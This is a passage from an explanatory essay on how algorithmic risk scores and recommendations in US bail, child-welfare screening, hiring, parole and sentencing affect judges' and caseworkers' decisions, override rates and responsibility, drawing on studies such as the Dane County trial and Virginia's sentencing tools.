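# How algorithmic recommendations shift responsibility away from human decision makers

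## What does it mean for a recommendation to shift responsibility?

Algorithmic decision support gives a person a computed score or suggested action before they make a decision. Public agencies and companies in the United States use it for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail, whether a caseworker investigates a family, or which job applications a recruiter reads. In most of these cases a person makes the final decision, but that does not establish how much the recommendation influenced it or who is responsible if the result is bad.

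### Bail, hotlines and hiring

After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for release before trial. Often the defendant must post a sum of money, called bail, or stay in jail. The judge typically has only a few minutes to decide, so many courts supply a risk score, a number or level that ranks cases by how likely a bad outcome is. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), draws on nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record. APPR, an initiative that helps courts run the tool, explains in *How the PSA Works* that it produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. The judge weighs these with everything else and decides. If a released defendant disappears or commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. But nobody finds out if the judge jails someone who would have come back and stayed out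 of trouble, because a jailed defendant has no chance to prove it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that this imbalance may push decision makers towards harshness. The imbalance also applies to sentencing, where judges in some states see risk tools too. The American Constitution Society (2018), in a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, stressed that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them.

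The best-documented hotline is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports suspected child neglect there, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to "screen in" the report and send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) defines the score as the predicted risk that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool.) The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood of harm. But officials carry out removals, so the score tracks harm only to the extent that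 they remove the right children. Before 2016, screeners did not learn how any family fared, whether or not they had sent an investigator. The failure the public notices is a dismissed report followed by a child's injury or death. A needless investigation also does damage, but mostly only the family knows about it.

In hiring, software usually acts before any person does. An employer buys a screening product from a vendor, the product scores or filters the applications, and a recruiter chooses among those that remain. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms and calculated that applicants would have to apply widely to be sure of reaching a human. An employer can notice a bad hire's poor work, but a recruiter who never opened a good applicant's application cannot notice the loss. The recruiter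 therefore makes only part of the hiring decision, and may have no part in rejecting a particular applicant.

### Scores, recommendations and thresholds

A score ranks cases, while a recommendation names an action, such as release without money bail. Somebody has to decide which scores call for which action. The economist Alex Albright calls this step a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) points out that many different recommendations are compatible with the same predictions. The score at which the recommendation changes is the threshold.

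Suppose two counties use the same tool, and in both a score of 5 means that 20 in every 100 defendants will miss court or commit a crime if released. None of these defendants can pay money bail, so the choice is between release and jail. Officials in the first county consider one such failure three times as bad as jailing one person needlessly. Releasing 100 people who score 5 then causes 20 × 3 = 60 units of harm, while jailing them causes 80, one for each person who would not have failed. The county therefore advises release. Officials in the second county consider a failure nine times as bad, so release causes 20 × 9 = 180 units of harm against the same 80, and the county advises money bail. In general, officials should advise release when the chance of failure is below 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of needless jailings they would accept to prevent one failure. The cut-off is 25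 per cent in the first county and 10 per cent in the second. Judges in the two counties therefore receive opposite advice about identical defendants with the same score from an equally accurate tool.

Few agencies do this arithmetic openly, and some lack the data to do it. The PSA on its own makes no recommendations. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells each jurisdiction to write a grid that converts pairs of scores into presumptive levels of release, and suggests that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others write it together. It also acknowledges that a jurisdiction new to the tool does not know its own success rate at any score until it has local data. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, people with the lowest score succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Local officials also add judgements that are unrelated to the score. A defendant with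 no record who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low, but many jurisdictions advise judges to consider stricter conditions anyway.

In Allegheny County, the default decision for reports with the lowest scores is to dismiss them, and the threshold for this default has also changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a rule that covered scores below 11 in households with no child under 12. By April 2024, the rule covered scores up to 12 in households where every child was at least seven (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Only the later rule covers a household with a score of 12 and one eight-year-old.

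The score itself is not neutral, since its designers chose what to predict. Allegheny's first model also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Still, the distinction between a score and a recommendation matters for responsibility. A judge who departs from a score disputes an estimate, but a judge can accept the estimate and still reject the recommendation because they disagree with the county about how much risk is tolerable.

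### From no algorithm to full automation

Albright describes four arrangements, ordered by increasing reliance on the algorithm. In the first, the human decides without any algorithmic information. In the second, the human sees only a prediction. In the third, the human sees a prediction and a recommendation. In the fourth, a rule turns the algorithm's output directly into the outcome. Much research compares the first and fourth to see whether an algorithm alone would outperform a human alone. Courts and agencies mostly use the second and third, but researchers had rarely studied the effect of adding a recommendation to a score separately until they looked at cases such as Kentucky's, where in 2011 the legislature attached advice to risk levels that judges could already see.

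One office can use several arrangements at once. For a mid-range score, an Allegheny screener sees the number and decides for herself. For a score above 17 in a household with a child under 16, the software replaces the number with a "high-risk protocol" notice and selects investigation by default. Dismissing the report requires a supervisor's explicit approval. For a low score, the software selects dismissal, but a screener who wants an investigation needs nobody's permission. Staff keep some discretion in each case, but it takes more effort to use in one direction than in the other.

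An override is a final human decision that departs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that humans override. (Judges who receive only a score have, strictly speaking, no recommendation to override.) A high rate may be good or bad. The human may have private information, meaning something the algorithm has no record of, such as what a caller said about the state of a child's bedroom, or the human may be wrong. Four terms describe how people handle advice, and the override rate alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

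Automation bias is following automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) calls the second error complacency, but this section counts both as automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject algorithmic advice even where it is more accurate than their own judgement. Anchoring occurs when a number seen early pulls a later judgement towards it. For example, a screener who reads "17" before reading the allegation may find the allegation more alarming. Selective deference means following the advice for some groups or kinds of case and not for others. If a judge accepts advice to release older defendants but rejects the same advice for young ones, the judge's overall override rate looks unremarkable and hides the difference.

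The far end of Albright's range is closer to ordinary practice than it sounds. Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person must review or approve each algorithmic output before it takes effect. A hiring filter that discards applications before a recruiter sees them does not qualify, even if a recruiter makes every job offer. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats such filters as decision makers in practice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, observes that the phrase "human in the loop" does not specify responsibility, and says employers should record who can change a score or filter and who approves each external action.

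### Four senses of responsibility

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguishes eight meanings of "responsible" for bail decisions alone, including having a task, having the authority to do it, owing an explanation, causing the result and deserving blame. Four senses matter most for understanding how advice affects a decision maker.

Causal influence is the difference that a person, a tool or a policy makes to the outcome. It does not imply a moral judgment, since a judge can cause a release that any reasonable colleague would have ordered. Felt responsibility is the decision maker's own sense that she must answer for the outcome. It can affect how carefully she examines a case, and outsiders can only infer it from what she says and does. Blame is what other people, such as voters, newspapers, superiors or the injured party, assign after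 the fact. Legal liability is what a court or regulator can impose, even on someone without moral fault, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's error.

A recommendation can reduce a person's influence over a decision without reducing the public blame she faces, while legal liability may fall on someone else. For example, a hotline screener takes a report about a nine-year-old boy, and the software marks the case low-risk and preselects dismissal. She has a doubt but leaves the setting unchanged, and three weeks later the boy is in hospital. She had less causal influence than she would have had without the tool, because the default and the managers who chose its threshold also affected the outcome. She may feel less responsible because the system had rated the family safe, or more responsible because she didn't act on her doubt. The local newspaper has her name but not the statistician's,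 so she gets the blame. If the family sues and local law allows the claim, the county may have to pay as her employer.

The four senses also call for different kinds of evidence. Court records can show that decisions changed when judges began receiving advice, which is evidence about influence, but they cannot show what the judges felt. A survey that asks the public to apportion blame for a fictional mistake does not directly show what a court would order.

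### Relief or absorption

Two accounts of what advice does to the human decision maker pull against each other.

On the first account, advice relieves the human of blame. A judge who releases a defendant on the legislature's recommendation can point to the legislature if the defendant commits a crime, which Albright calls reputational cover. The recommendation may also ease the judge's own conscience. Adensamer and colleagues note that people working in groups tend to hand responsibility to one another, and that people show the same tendency when working with automated systems. If this account is right, a recommendation can change decisions without adding new information about the case, because it makes one kind of mistake less damaging for the person who makes it. The cover protects only a judge who follows the advice, and a judge who departs from it may be more exposed to blame than before.

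On the rival account, a nominal human reviewer absorbs blame that belongs to designers and agencies, an idea best known through Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Adensamer and colleagues describe how this might happen in an office. Management brings in a tool, expects faster decisions, and leaves caseworkers formally responsible for results that they now influence less and may not be able to explain. Blame can also shift this way in hiring, where vendors and employers divide the work. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends contracts that make vendors answerable for training data and employers for configuration and monitoring. It also recommends that employers train recruiters on legal responsibility for discriminatory outcomes. That training is sensible, but it does not enable recruiters to inspect the vendor's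 data.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines for blame. Relief means that the human takes less blame than she would have without advice, and absorption means that she takes more than her share of control warrants. Suppose a judge working alone has all the control over a decision and takes all the blame, and a recommendation cuts her control to a third and her blame to two thirds. She takes less blame than she would have alone, but some of it belongs to whoever wrote the policy. A researcher can test for relief by presenting the same mistake with and without advice and asking people whom they blame. Absorption is harder to establish, because the researcher has to measure how much control the reviewer really had and decide how much blame that control deserves, which reasonable people disagree about.

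## How often do judges override risk tools, and are they right to?

A judge who never saw a risk tool's advice would still agree with it much of the time. How often judges override the advice is therefore not enough to measure how much control they keep over their decisions. We can't conclude from a low override rate alone that judges are rubber-stamping the advice, or from a high one that they are thinking independently.

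### Agreement without influence

Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, a tool recommends release for 80 per cent, and the two are statistically independent. They would agree on release in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and on jail in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so the override rate would be 32 per cent even if the judge never looked at the advice. If both release rates were 95 per cent, the override rate would be under 10 per cent, still with no influence from the tool. In real courts, agreement without any influence is usually higher than this, because judges' decisions and tools' recommendations both depend on things like a long criminal record.

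A tool can also strongly influence judges who often override it. Suppose a tool recommends jail for 100 defendants. A judge would have jailed 20 of them on her own, but she jails 45 after reading the advice. She has overridden the tool in 55 cases, yet it has more than doubled the number of defendants she jails.

To measure a tool's influence, researchers need to estimate what judges would have decided without its advice. The most reliable way is to give judges the advice in some cases and withhold it in others at random. Where that isn't allowed, researchers can compare defendants just below and just above the score at which the recommendation changes. These defendants are nearly identical but receive opposite recommendations, so a sudden jump in the jailing rate at that score probably comes from what the judge saw. A weaker method is to compare decisions before and after a court adopts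 a tool, because courts usually change several things at once. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, point out that Dane County, Wisconsin, shortened the wait between arrest and first hearing ten months before it introduced its tool. A before-and-after comparison there could easily confuse the effects of the two reforms.

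Dane County instead randomised whether the judge saw the tool's recommendations, which produced a real version of the 68 per cent example. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendations 69.9 per cent of the time when the judge had not seen them and 75.5 per cent when the judge had. The judge therefore overrode 24.5 per cent of the recommendations shown, but showing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, mistakenly gives 70 per cent as the rate at which judges followed advice they had seen, when it is the rate for advice they had not seen.

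### Override rates in bail and parole

The table below gives override rates from three American settings. The figures for a large mid-Atlantic city come from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The parole figures come from *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of people released from Georgia's prisons between 2013 and 2015. Parole officers there see a risk score from 1 to 10 and a recommended level of supervision, then choose the level themselves.

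| Setting | Recommendation | What counts as an override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | Release | The defendant stays in jail, including for unpaid bail | 12% |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | Detain | The defendant gets out before trial | 54% |
| Bail, Dane County (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | Release without cash bail | The judge sets cash bail | 11% |
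| Bail, Dane County (Ben-Michael and colleagues) | Cash bail | The judge releases without cash bail | 48% |
| Parole, Georgia, scores next to a threshold (Assamidanov and Powell) | A supervision level | The officer chooses another level | 15% stricter, 11% laxer |

Bail judges in both places overrode about half of the harsh recommendations but few of the lenient ones. The overall override rate obscures this difference. In the mid-Atlantic city, it was only 18 per cent because the tool recommended detention in 16 per cent of cases.

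Override rates depend on how researchers define an override. In the mid-Atlantic city, when a judge sets bail for a defendant whom the tool recommended releasing, the researchers count it as an override only if the defendant cannot pay. In Dane County, setting cash bail counts as an override whether or not the defendant pays. About 37 per cent of the defendants who got out in the mid-Atlantic city had a money condition, so the Dane County definition would give the city a much higher rate. Rates can also change over time. Judges in Virginia's sentencing courts came to use the scores less, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

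Judges can override a tool often and still be influenced by it, as the mid-Atlantic judges were. They released more than half of the people whom the tool recommended detaining. Yet at the threshold where the recommendation switches from release to detain, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points. The score on the judge's page also changes from 5 to 6 there, so the drop measures the combined effect of the score and the recommendation.

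### The tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

An override rate is meaningful only if judges have something definite to override. In July 2020 Pennsylvania's courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which gives a score from 0 to 18 by adding up points for facts such as age, sex and prior convictions. It was meant to help judges find candidates for alternatives to the usual sentence. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless" and "a non-thing".

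Pruss argues that judges disliked this tool because of the organisation around it. Researchers usually explain algorithm aversion by people's distrust of the tools or fear of losing power to them, but Pruss rejects that explanation here because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this instrument. The tool only advises judges to seek more information, normally a pre-sentence report on the defendant, and counties differ widely in how routinely their judges order such reports. The commission had also removed most of what the tool displayed after years of criticism from the public and from probation officers. An earlier version showed a defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version shows "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk and "NA" if not, so a judge cannot tell from it whether the defendant is unusually safe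 or unusually dangerous. The commission had trouble getting information about the tool to judges as well.

In these conditions an override rate would mean very little. A judge in a county where reports are routine would appear to follow the advice, and a judge in a county where they are rare would appear to override it, even if neither had read it. The commission's early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentencing, which fits what the judges told Pruss. Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and they probably knew more about risk tools than most, so judges in general may have paid the tool even less attention than the interviews suggest. Pruss calls the judges' behaviour algorithm aversion, though a two-word text box was probably no more accurate than their own judgement.

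### The Dane County trial

Dane County's judges did read the output of their tool, the PSA, and the county's trial is the best evidence on what happened when they did. In the trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated scores for people coming to a first hearing from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. The judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence as cases arrived, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

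The printout recommended a signature bond (a promise to return, with no payment) when both scores were 4 or lower and there was no violence flag. It recommended a large cash bail if either score was 6 or the flag was present, and a small one otherwise. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family. The statistical papers treat all the decisions as those of one judge, who had the printout in only some cases, but the county's final report refers to commissioners (its term for the officials who run first hearings) in the plural. Either way, the trial took place in one courtroom, so it provides little evidence of how judges differ.

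The advice changed some decisions. For example, in the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that 58 per cent of defendants with a score of 5 for new crime got a signature bond without the printout, and 45 per cent did with it. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of 500 dollars or less. But about 28 per cent of defendants in the printout group committed a new offence before their case ended, against 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

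Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA did not rank risk well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a small cash bail. If that is right, even a far better tool could not have reduced crime much by improving bail decisions.

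### Did the advice make the judge more accurate?

Needless bail is a harm in itself, so a decision can be better or worse even if bail deters nobody. The journal version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts two errors: setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and giving a signature bond to someone whom police then arrest again. Researchers cannot observe the first error directly, because they cannot see what a defendant given cash bail would have done without it.

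Randomisation solves this problem. Because chance determined which cases came with a printout, the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond must be about the same in both groups. Suppose it is 70 per cent. If, without printouts, 52 per cent of all defendants get signature bonds and behave well, the other 18 of those 70 percentage points must be defendants who received needless bail. If the figure with printouts is 53 per cent, needless bail has fallen to 17 per cent. Nobody knows the true share, but it cancels out when the two groups are compared.

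The 52 and 53 per cent are close to the real figures. In the first-year counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4 per cent of defendants without a printout got a signature bond and committed no new crime, against 53.1 per cent with one. The share who got a signature bond and committed a new crime was 22.4 per cent without a printout and 21.3 per cent with one. Together, the two changes amount to a fall of 1.7 percentage points in total errors. A rough calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the counts rule out a large improvement but not a small, useful one. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more careful method, also found no significant change in accuracy. They used only about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial.

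A judge who has read hundreds of printouts might also start to apply the tool's logic in cases without a printout, which would make the measured effect too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that this did not happen and limited the analysis to each person's first arrest to make the assumption safer.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the small effects and frequent overrides as evidence against over-reliance. That is reasonable for the average case, but automation bias concerns cases where the advice is wrong, and a judge who often overrides the tool might still defer to it in many of those.

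Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that applying the recommendations automatically would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge set. They prefer the judge to the tool whenever a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime, and the evidence does not favour the tool under any weighting they tried. But the tool recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge, working alone, set it in 25 per cent. A stricter policy will tend to produce more needless bail even if it ranks defendants better, because it sets more bail. The comparison therefore reflects both how well the tool predicts and where the county put its thresholds.

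### Comparing judges and algorithms at equal strictness

To compare predictions without the effect of strictness, researchers have the algorithm release the same share of defendants as the judges and check which group behaves better. Kleinberg and colleagues did this for New York City in 2018. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, Kleinberg's team trained an algorithm on past cases, then used the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In their simulations, releasing people in order of predicted risk, lowest first, could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest defendants, and gave too much weight to the current charge.

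No judge in New York saw that algorithm's output, so the study compares a human alone with an algorithm alone. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who saw the advice and chose whether to override it. Their data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, and the researchers had the same reports. The law in the city they studied also requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

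The method relies on judges working in shifts. Which judge a defendant gets depends on the time of arrest, so assignment is effectively random within a shift pattern. The judges therefore see similar defendants, and differences in their results reflect differences between the judges.

The researchers then hold each judge's release rate fixed. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 136 miss court or are arrested, a misconduct rate of 17 per cent. The fair comparison is with the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If the judge overrode the tool only because she wanted to release more or fewer people, she would have released those 800, and her misconduct rate would equal the algorithm's.

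Judges jailed some of those 800 defendants, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown. A judge who released every low-scoring defendant would reveal the misconduct rate for the whole group. If no such judge exists, the researchers extrapolate from the ones who come close. Suppose one judge released 80 per cent of the low-scoring group and saw misconduct of 13.2 per cent, while another released 90 per cent and saw 13.6 per cent. A straight line through these two points reaches 14 per cent at full release. The algorithm's 800 would then produce 112 failures, against the judge's 136, so her overrides led to 24 extra failures, or 3 percentage points. The real study fits the line through all 62 judges and repeats the exercise at many thresholds.

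The same method can also compare a judge with chance. If 15 per cent of the 1,000 defendants would misbehave when released, releasing 800 of them by lottery would produce 120 failures, fewer than the judge's 136. A judge can do worse than a lottery only if the people she jails are, on average, safer than the people she releases, as in this example, where only 14 of the 200 people in jail would have misbehaved.

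Angelova and colleagues found that, on average, defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's at the same release rate, an increase of about 15 per cent. They estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 per cent did better. They also estimate that nearly 70 per cent of all judges did no better than a random release rule. Luck does not explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

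The finding about chance is less secure than the others. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could be as low as about 40 per cent. It also depends on the hardest extrapolation, to a world in which judges release everyone. In the data, judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those misbehaved. The estimated rate if everyone were released is 14.7 per cent. Taken literally, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved. Allowing for two standard errors in the 14.7 per cent, the share of jailed defendants who would have misbehaved could be anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent. Angelova and colleagues note that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate. The number of defendants who misbehave would still rise, from about 13 to about 15 per 100, because more people would be free.

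Dane County's tool did worse than the judge and the mid-Atlantic tool did better than most judges, but the two results are compatible. The Dane County comparison kept the tool's stricter thresholds, while the mid-Atlantic comparison removed the difference in strictness between the tool and the judges. The mid-Atlantic tool was also built and tested on local defendants and predicted almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model, whereas Dane County's tool, the PSA, ranked risk poorly there. The Dane County judge may also have been better than most, which a trial in a single courtroom cannot rule out.

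### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and the rest. Both groups overrode it about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race, party and past work as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

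Private information seems to explain the difference. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, which are weak predictors of risk. They were more lenient than the better judges towards people charged with violence against an adult and people for whom the court's pretrial officer had noted a specific danger, even though both facts predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money.

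The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. Angelova and colleagues treat this reaction as noise in the judges' predictions, though judges might also react this way after being reminded how a bad release looks in public.

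The better judges were 9.9 percentage points less likely to set money bail and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision before trial, and they ordered drug and alcohol conditions more often. If supervision and treatment reduce misconduct, some of these judges' advantage comes from ordering them, and the judges may have been less exceptional at choosing whom to release than their results suggest. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention cannot reproduce that part of their advantage.

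### Good reasons to override an accurate prediction

An override counts as a mistake in all of this research if it leads to more misconduct at the same release rate. A judge with other aims could accept every prediction and still do badly on that measure.

A judge might care more about violence than about missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, and again with each offence weighted by its cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, so differing views of what counts as serious do not explain the result. A trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness does not explain it either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk, and these judges tended to be the more accurate ones.

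A harder case is a judge who thinks jail hurts some people more than others. Suppose that for most defendants she would accept four needless jailings to prevent one failure, so she releases those whose risk is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. For a mother with sole care of small children she might accept only two, which raises the cut-off to 33 per cent. She would then release such a mother at 30 per cent risk and jail someone else at 25 per cent. The algorithm would do the reverse, which would lead to less misconduct, but many people would think the judge had made the better decisions.

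Part of Angelova and colleagues' answer is that the law does not allow judges in this city to weigh such things. They accept that if judges do so anyway, the results show that judges are not following the law, and not necessarily that they predict badly. They also checked whether the pattern held within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and in every group at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Broad favouritism towards one of these groups is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but mercy towards carers or people about to lose a job still could, because such people are found in every group. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues tested for special treatment by employment and marital status, and the algorithm still did better. Mercy also would not explain why weaker judges jailed more people after an unrelated crime or held a missing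 telephone number against a defendant.

The law does not settle whether an override is right when judges may pursue several aims. A sentencing judge can consider what an offender deserves, so the law may allow an override that increases reoffending.

Parole supervision differs because the officer's decision is meant to change how the person behaves. In Georgia, 62 per cent of parolees whose officers followed the tool's recommendation were arrested again within three years, compared with 55 per cent of those supervised more strictly than recommended and 63 per cent of those supervised less strictly. After adjusting for other differences, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that the stricter overrides lowered the rearrest rate by 5 to 8 percentage points, and they find no significant effect of the lenient ones. They conclude that officers used their discretion well, since leniency saved effort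 without a detectable increase in rearrests.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees were assigned to officers at random, but they compare parolees who received an override with those who did not, and officers chose who received one. They argue that officers pick out the more dangerous parolees for strict supervision, which would make the true benefit larger. Yet the parolees officers picked were older on average and had fewer previous felony, property and drug arrests, which are all usually associated with less reoffending. Adjusting for criminal history and other recorded facts reduces the gap but does not remove it, and officers may have acted on unrecorded facts. Even if strict supervision did prevent arrests, it might have done the same for parolees chosen at random, in which case Georgia would need more supervision but not necessarily more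 discretion.

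## Whose cases do judges treat differently from the recommendation?

Judges who override half of a tool's harsh recommendations decide which defendants get more lenient treatment. If they follow the tool's advice for some groups but not for others, which is called selective deference, defendants with the same score can receive different rulings.

Suppose a tool gives the same spread of scores to 100 defendants in group A and 100 in group B, and recommends release without bail for 80 in each. Before the court adopted the tool, judges released 50 from each group. They now override 10 per cent of the release recommendations in group A and 30 per cent in group B, and follow every recommendation to set bail. They release 72 people from group A and 56 from group B. Release rates have risen in both groups, but they were equal before and now differ by 16 percentage points.

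Overrides can also narrow a gap. Suppose members of group B score higher, so the tool recommends release for 80 of 100 people in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. If judges followed every recommendation, the gap would be 30 points. If they instead follow all the advice for group A but release half of the 50 people in group B for whom the tool recommended bail, they release 75 from group B and the gap shrinks to 5 points. Some child-welfare workers have reduced racial gaps by departing from their tool in this way. An audit of the tool alone would mislead about both courts, because it would find no gap in the first and a large one in the second.

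### Virginia's two sentencing tools

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of keeping 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk tool to select them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) examined how judges responded to the tool's recommendations.

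The nonviolent tool went statewide in July 2002. As Stevenson and Doleac (2019) explain in an earlier working paper, it covered drug, theft and fraud cases in which the defendant had no violent convictions and the state's voluntary guidelines called for jail or prison. It predicted whether the defendant would get a new felony conviction within three years. If the score fell below a cut-off, a ticked box on the front of the judge's worksheet read "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter stay in jail. A second tool, introduced a year earlier for rape and sexual assault, could only make the advice harsher. Scores above the first, second and third cut-offs raised the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 and 300 per cent respectively.

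Sentences jumped at the cut-offs, which suggests that judges responded to the advice. Nonviolent defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The *Online Appendix* to Stevenson and Doleac (2023) puts the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, against an average sentence of 10.7 months. People convicted of sex offences who scored just above the first cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34 per cent longer.

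Judges still overrode much of the advice. They diverted only 44 per cent of the nonviolent defendants the tool recommended for diversion, and 16 per cent of those without a recommendation. Prosecutors effectively made some of these choices. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas. Prosecutors can see the scores while they negotiate, and a plea agreement can fix the sentence.

Although the nonviolent tool could only recommend leniency, it did not reduce incarceration overall. Sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk but rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest, apparently because judges treated the lack of a leniency recommendation as a warning. The sex-offence tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated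 and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Judges seem to have reduced sentences for low scorers by more than they raised them for high scorers. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them a second opinion to cite if a lenient sentence went wrong.

Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety, although moving jail time from safer to riskier people should have reduced crime. In the working paper, they estimated that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. In the later appendix, the estimated rise is 0.8 points, which could be chance. Neither version includes estimates of reoffending for sex offenders, because their sentences are so long. Jail did prevent some crime, since nonviolent defendants just above the cut-off were 8 points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

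Part of the explanation is that the tool predicted poorly. In the appendix's data, a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A machine-learning model with much more information reached only 59 per cent. The rest may be that judges were unwilling to act on youth, one of the tool's strongest predictors.

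### Leniency towards the young

Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score in Virginia, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only 9. Judges, however, were more lenient with young defendants. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. In the appendix's comparison of defendants before the same judge, the younger ones' sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

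After the tool was introduced, defendants under 23 still became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12 per cent relative to older defendants' sentences. To measure how much judges had softened the tool's effect, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed its recommendations. A recommendation for "alternative punishment" does not specify a sentence, so their appendix reports results under several rules for assigning one. The table shows changes in the chance of incarceration, in percentage points. "Low scorers" are defendants below the cut-off.

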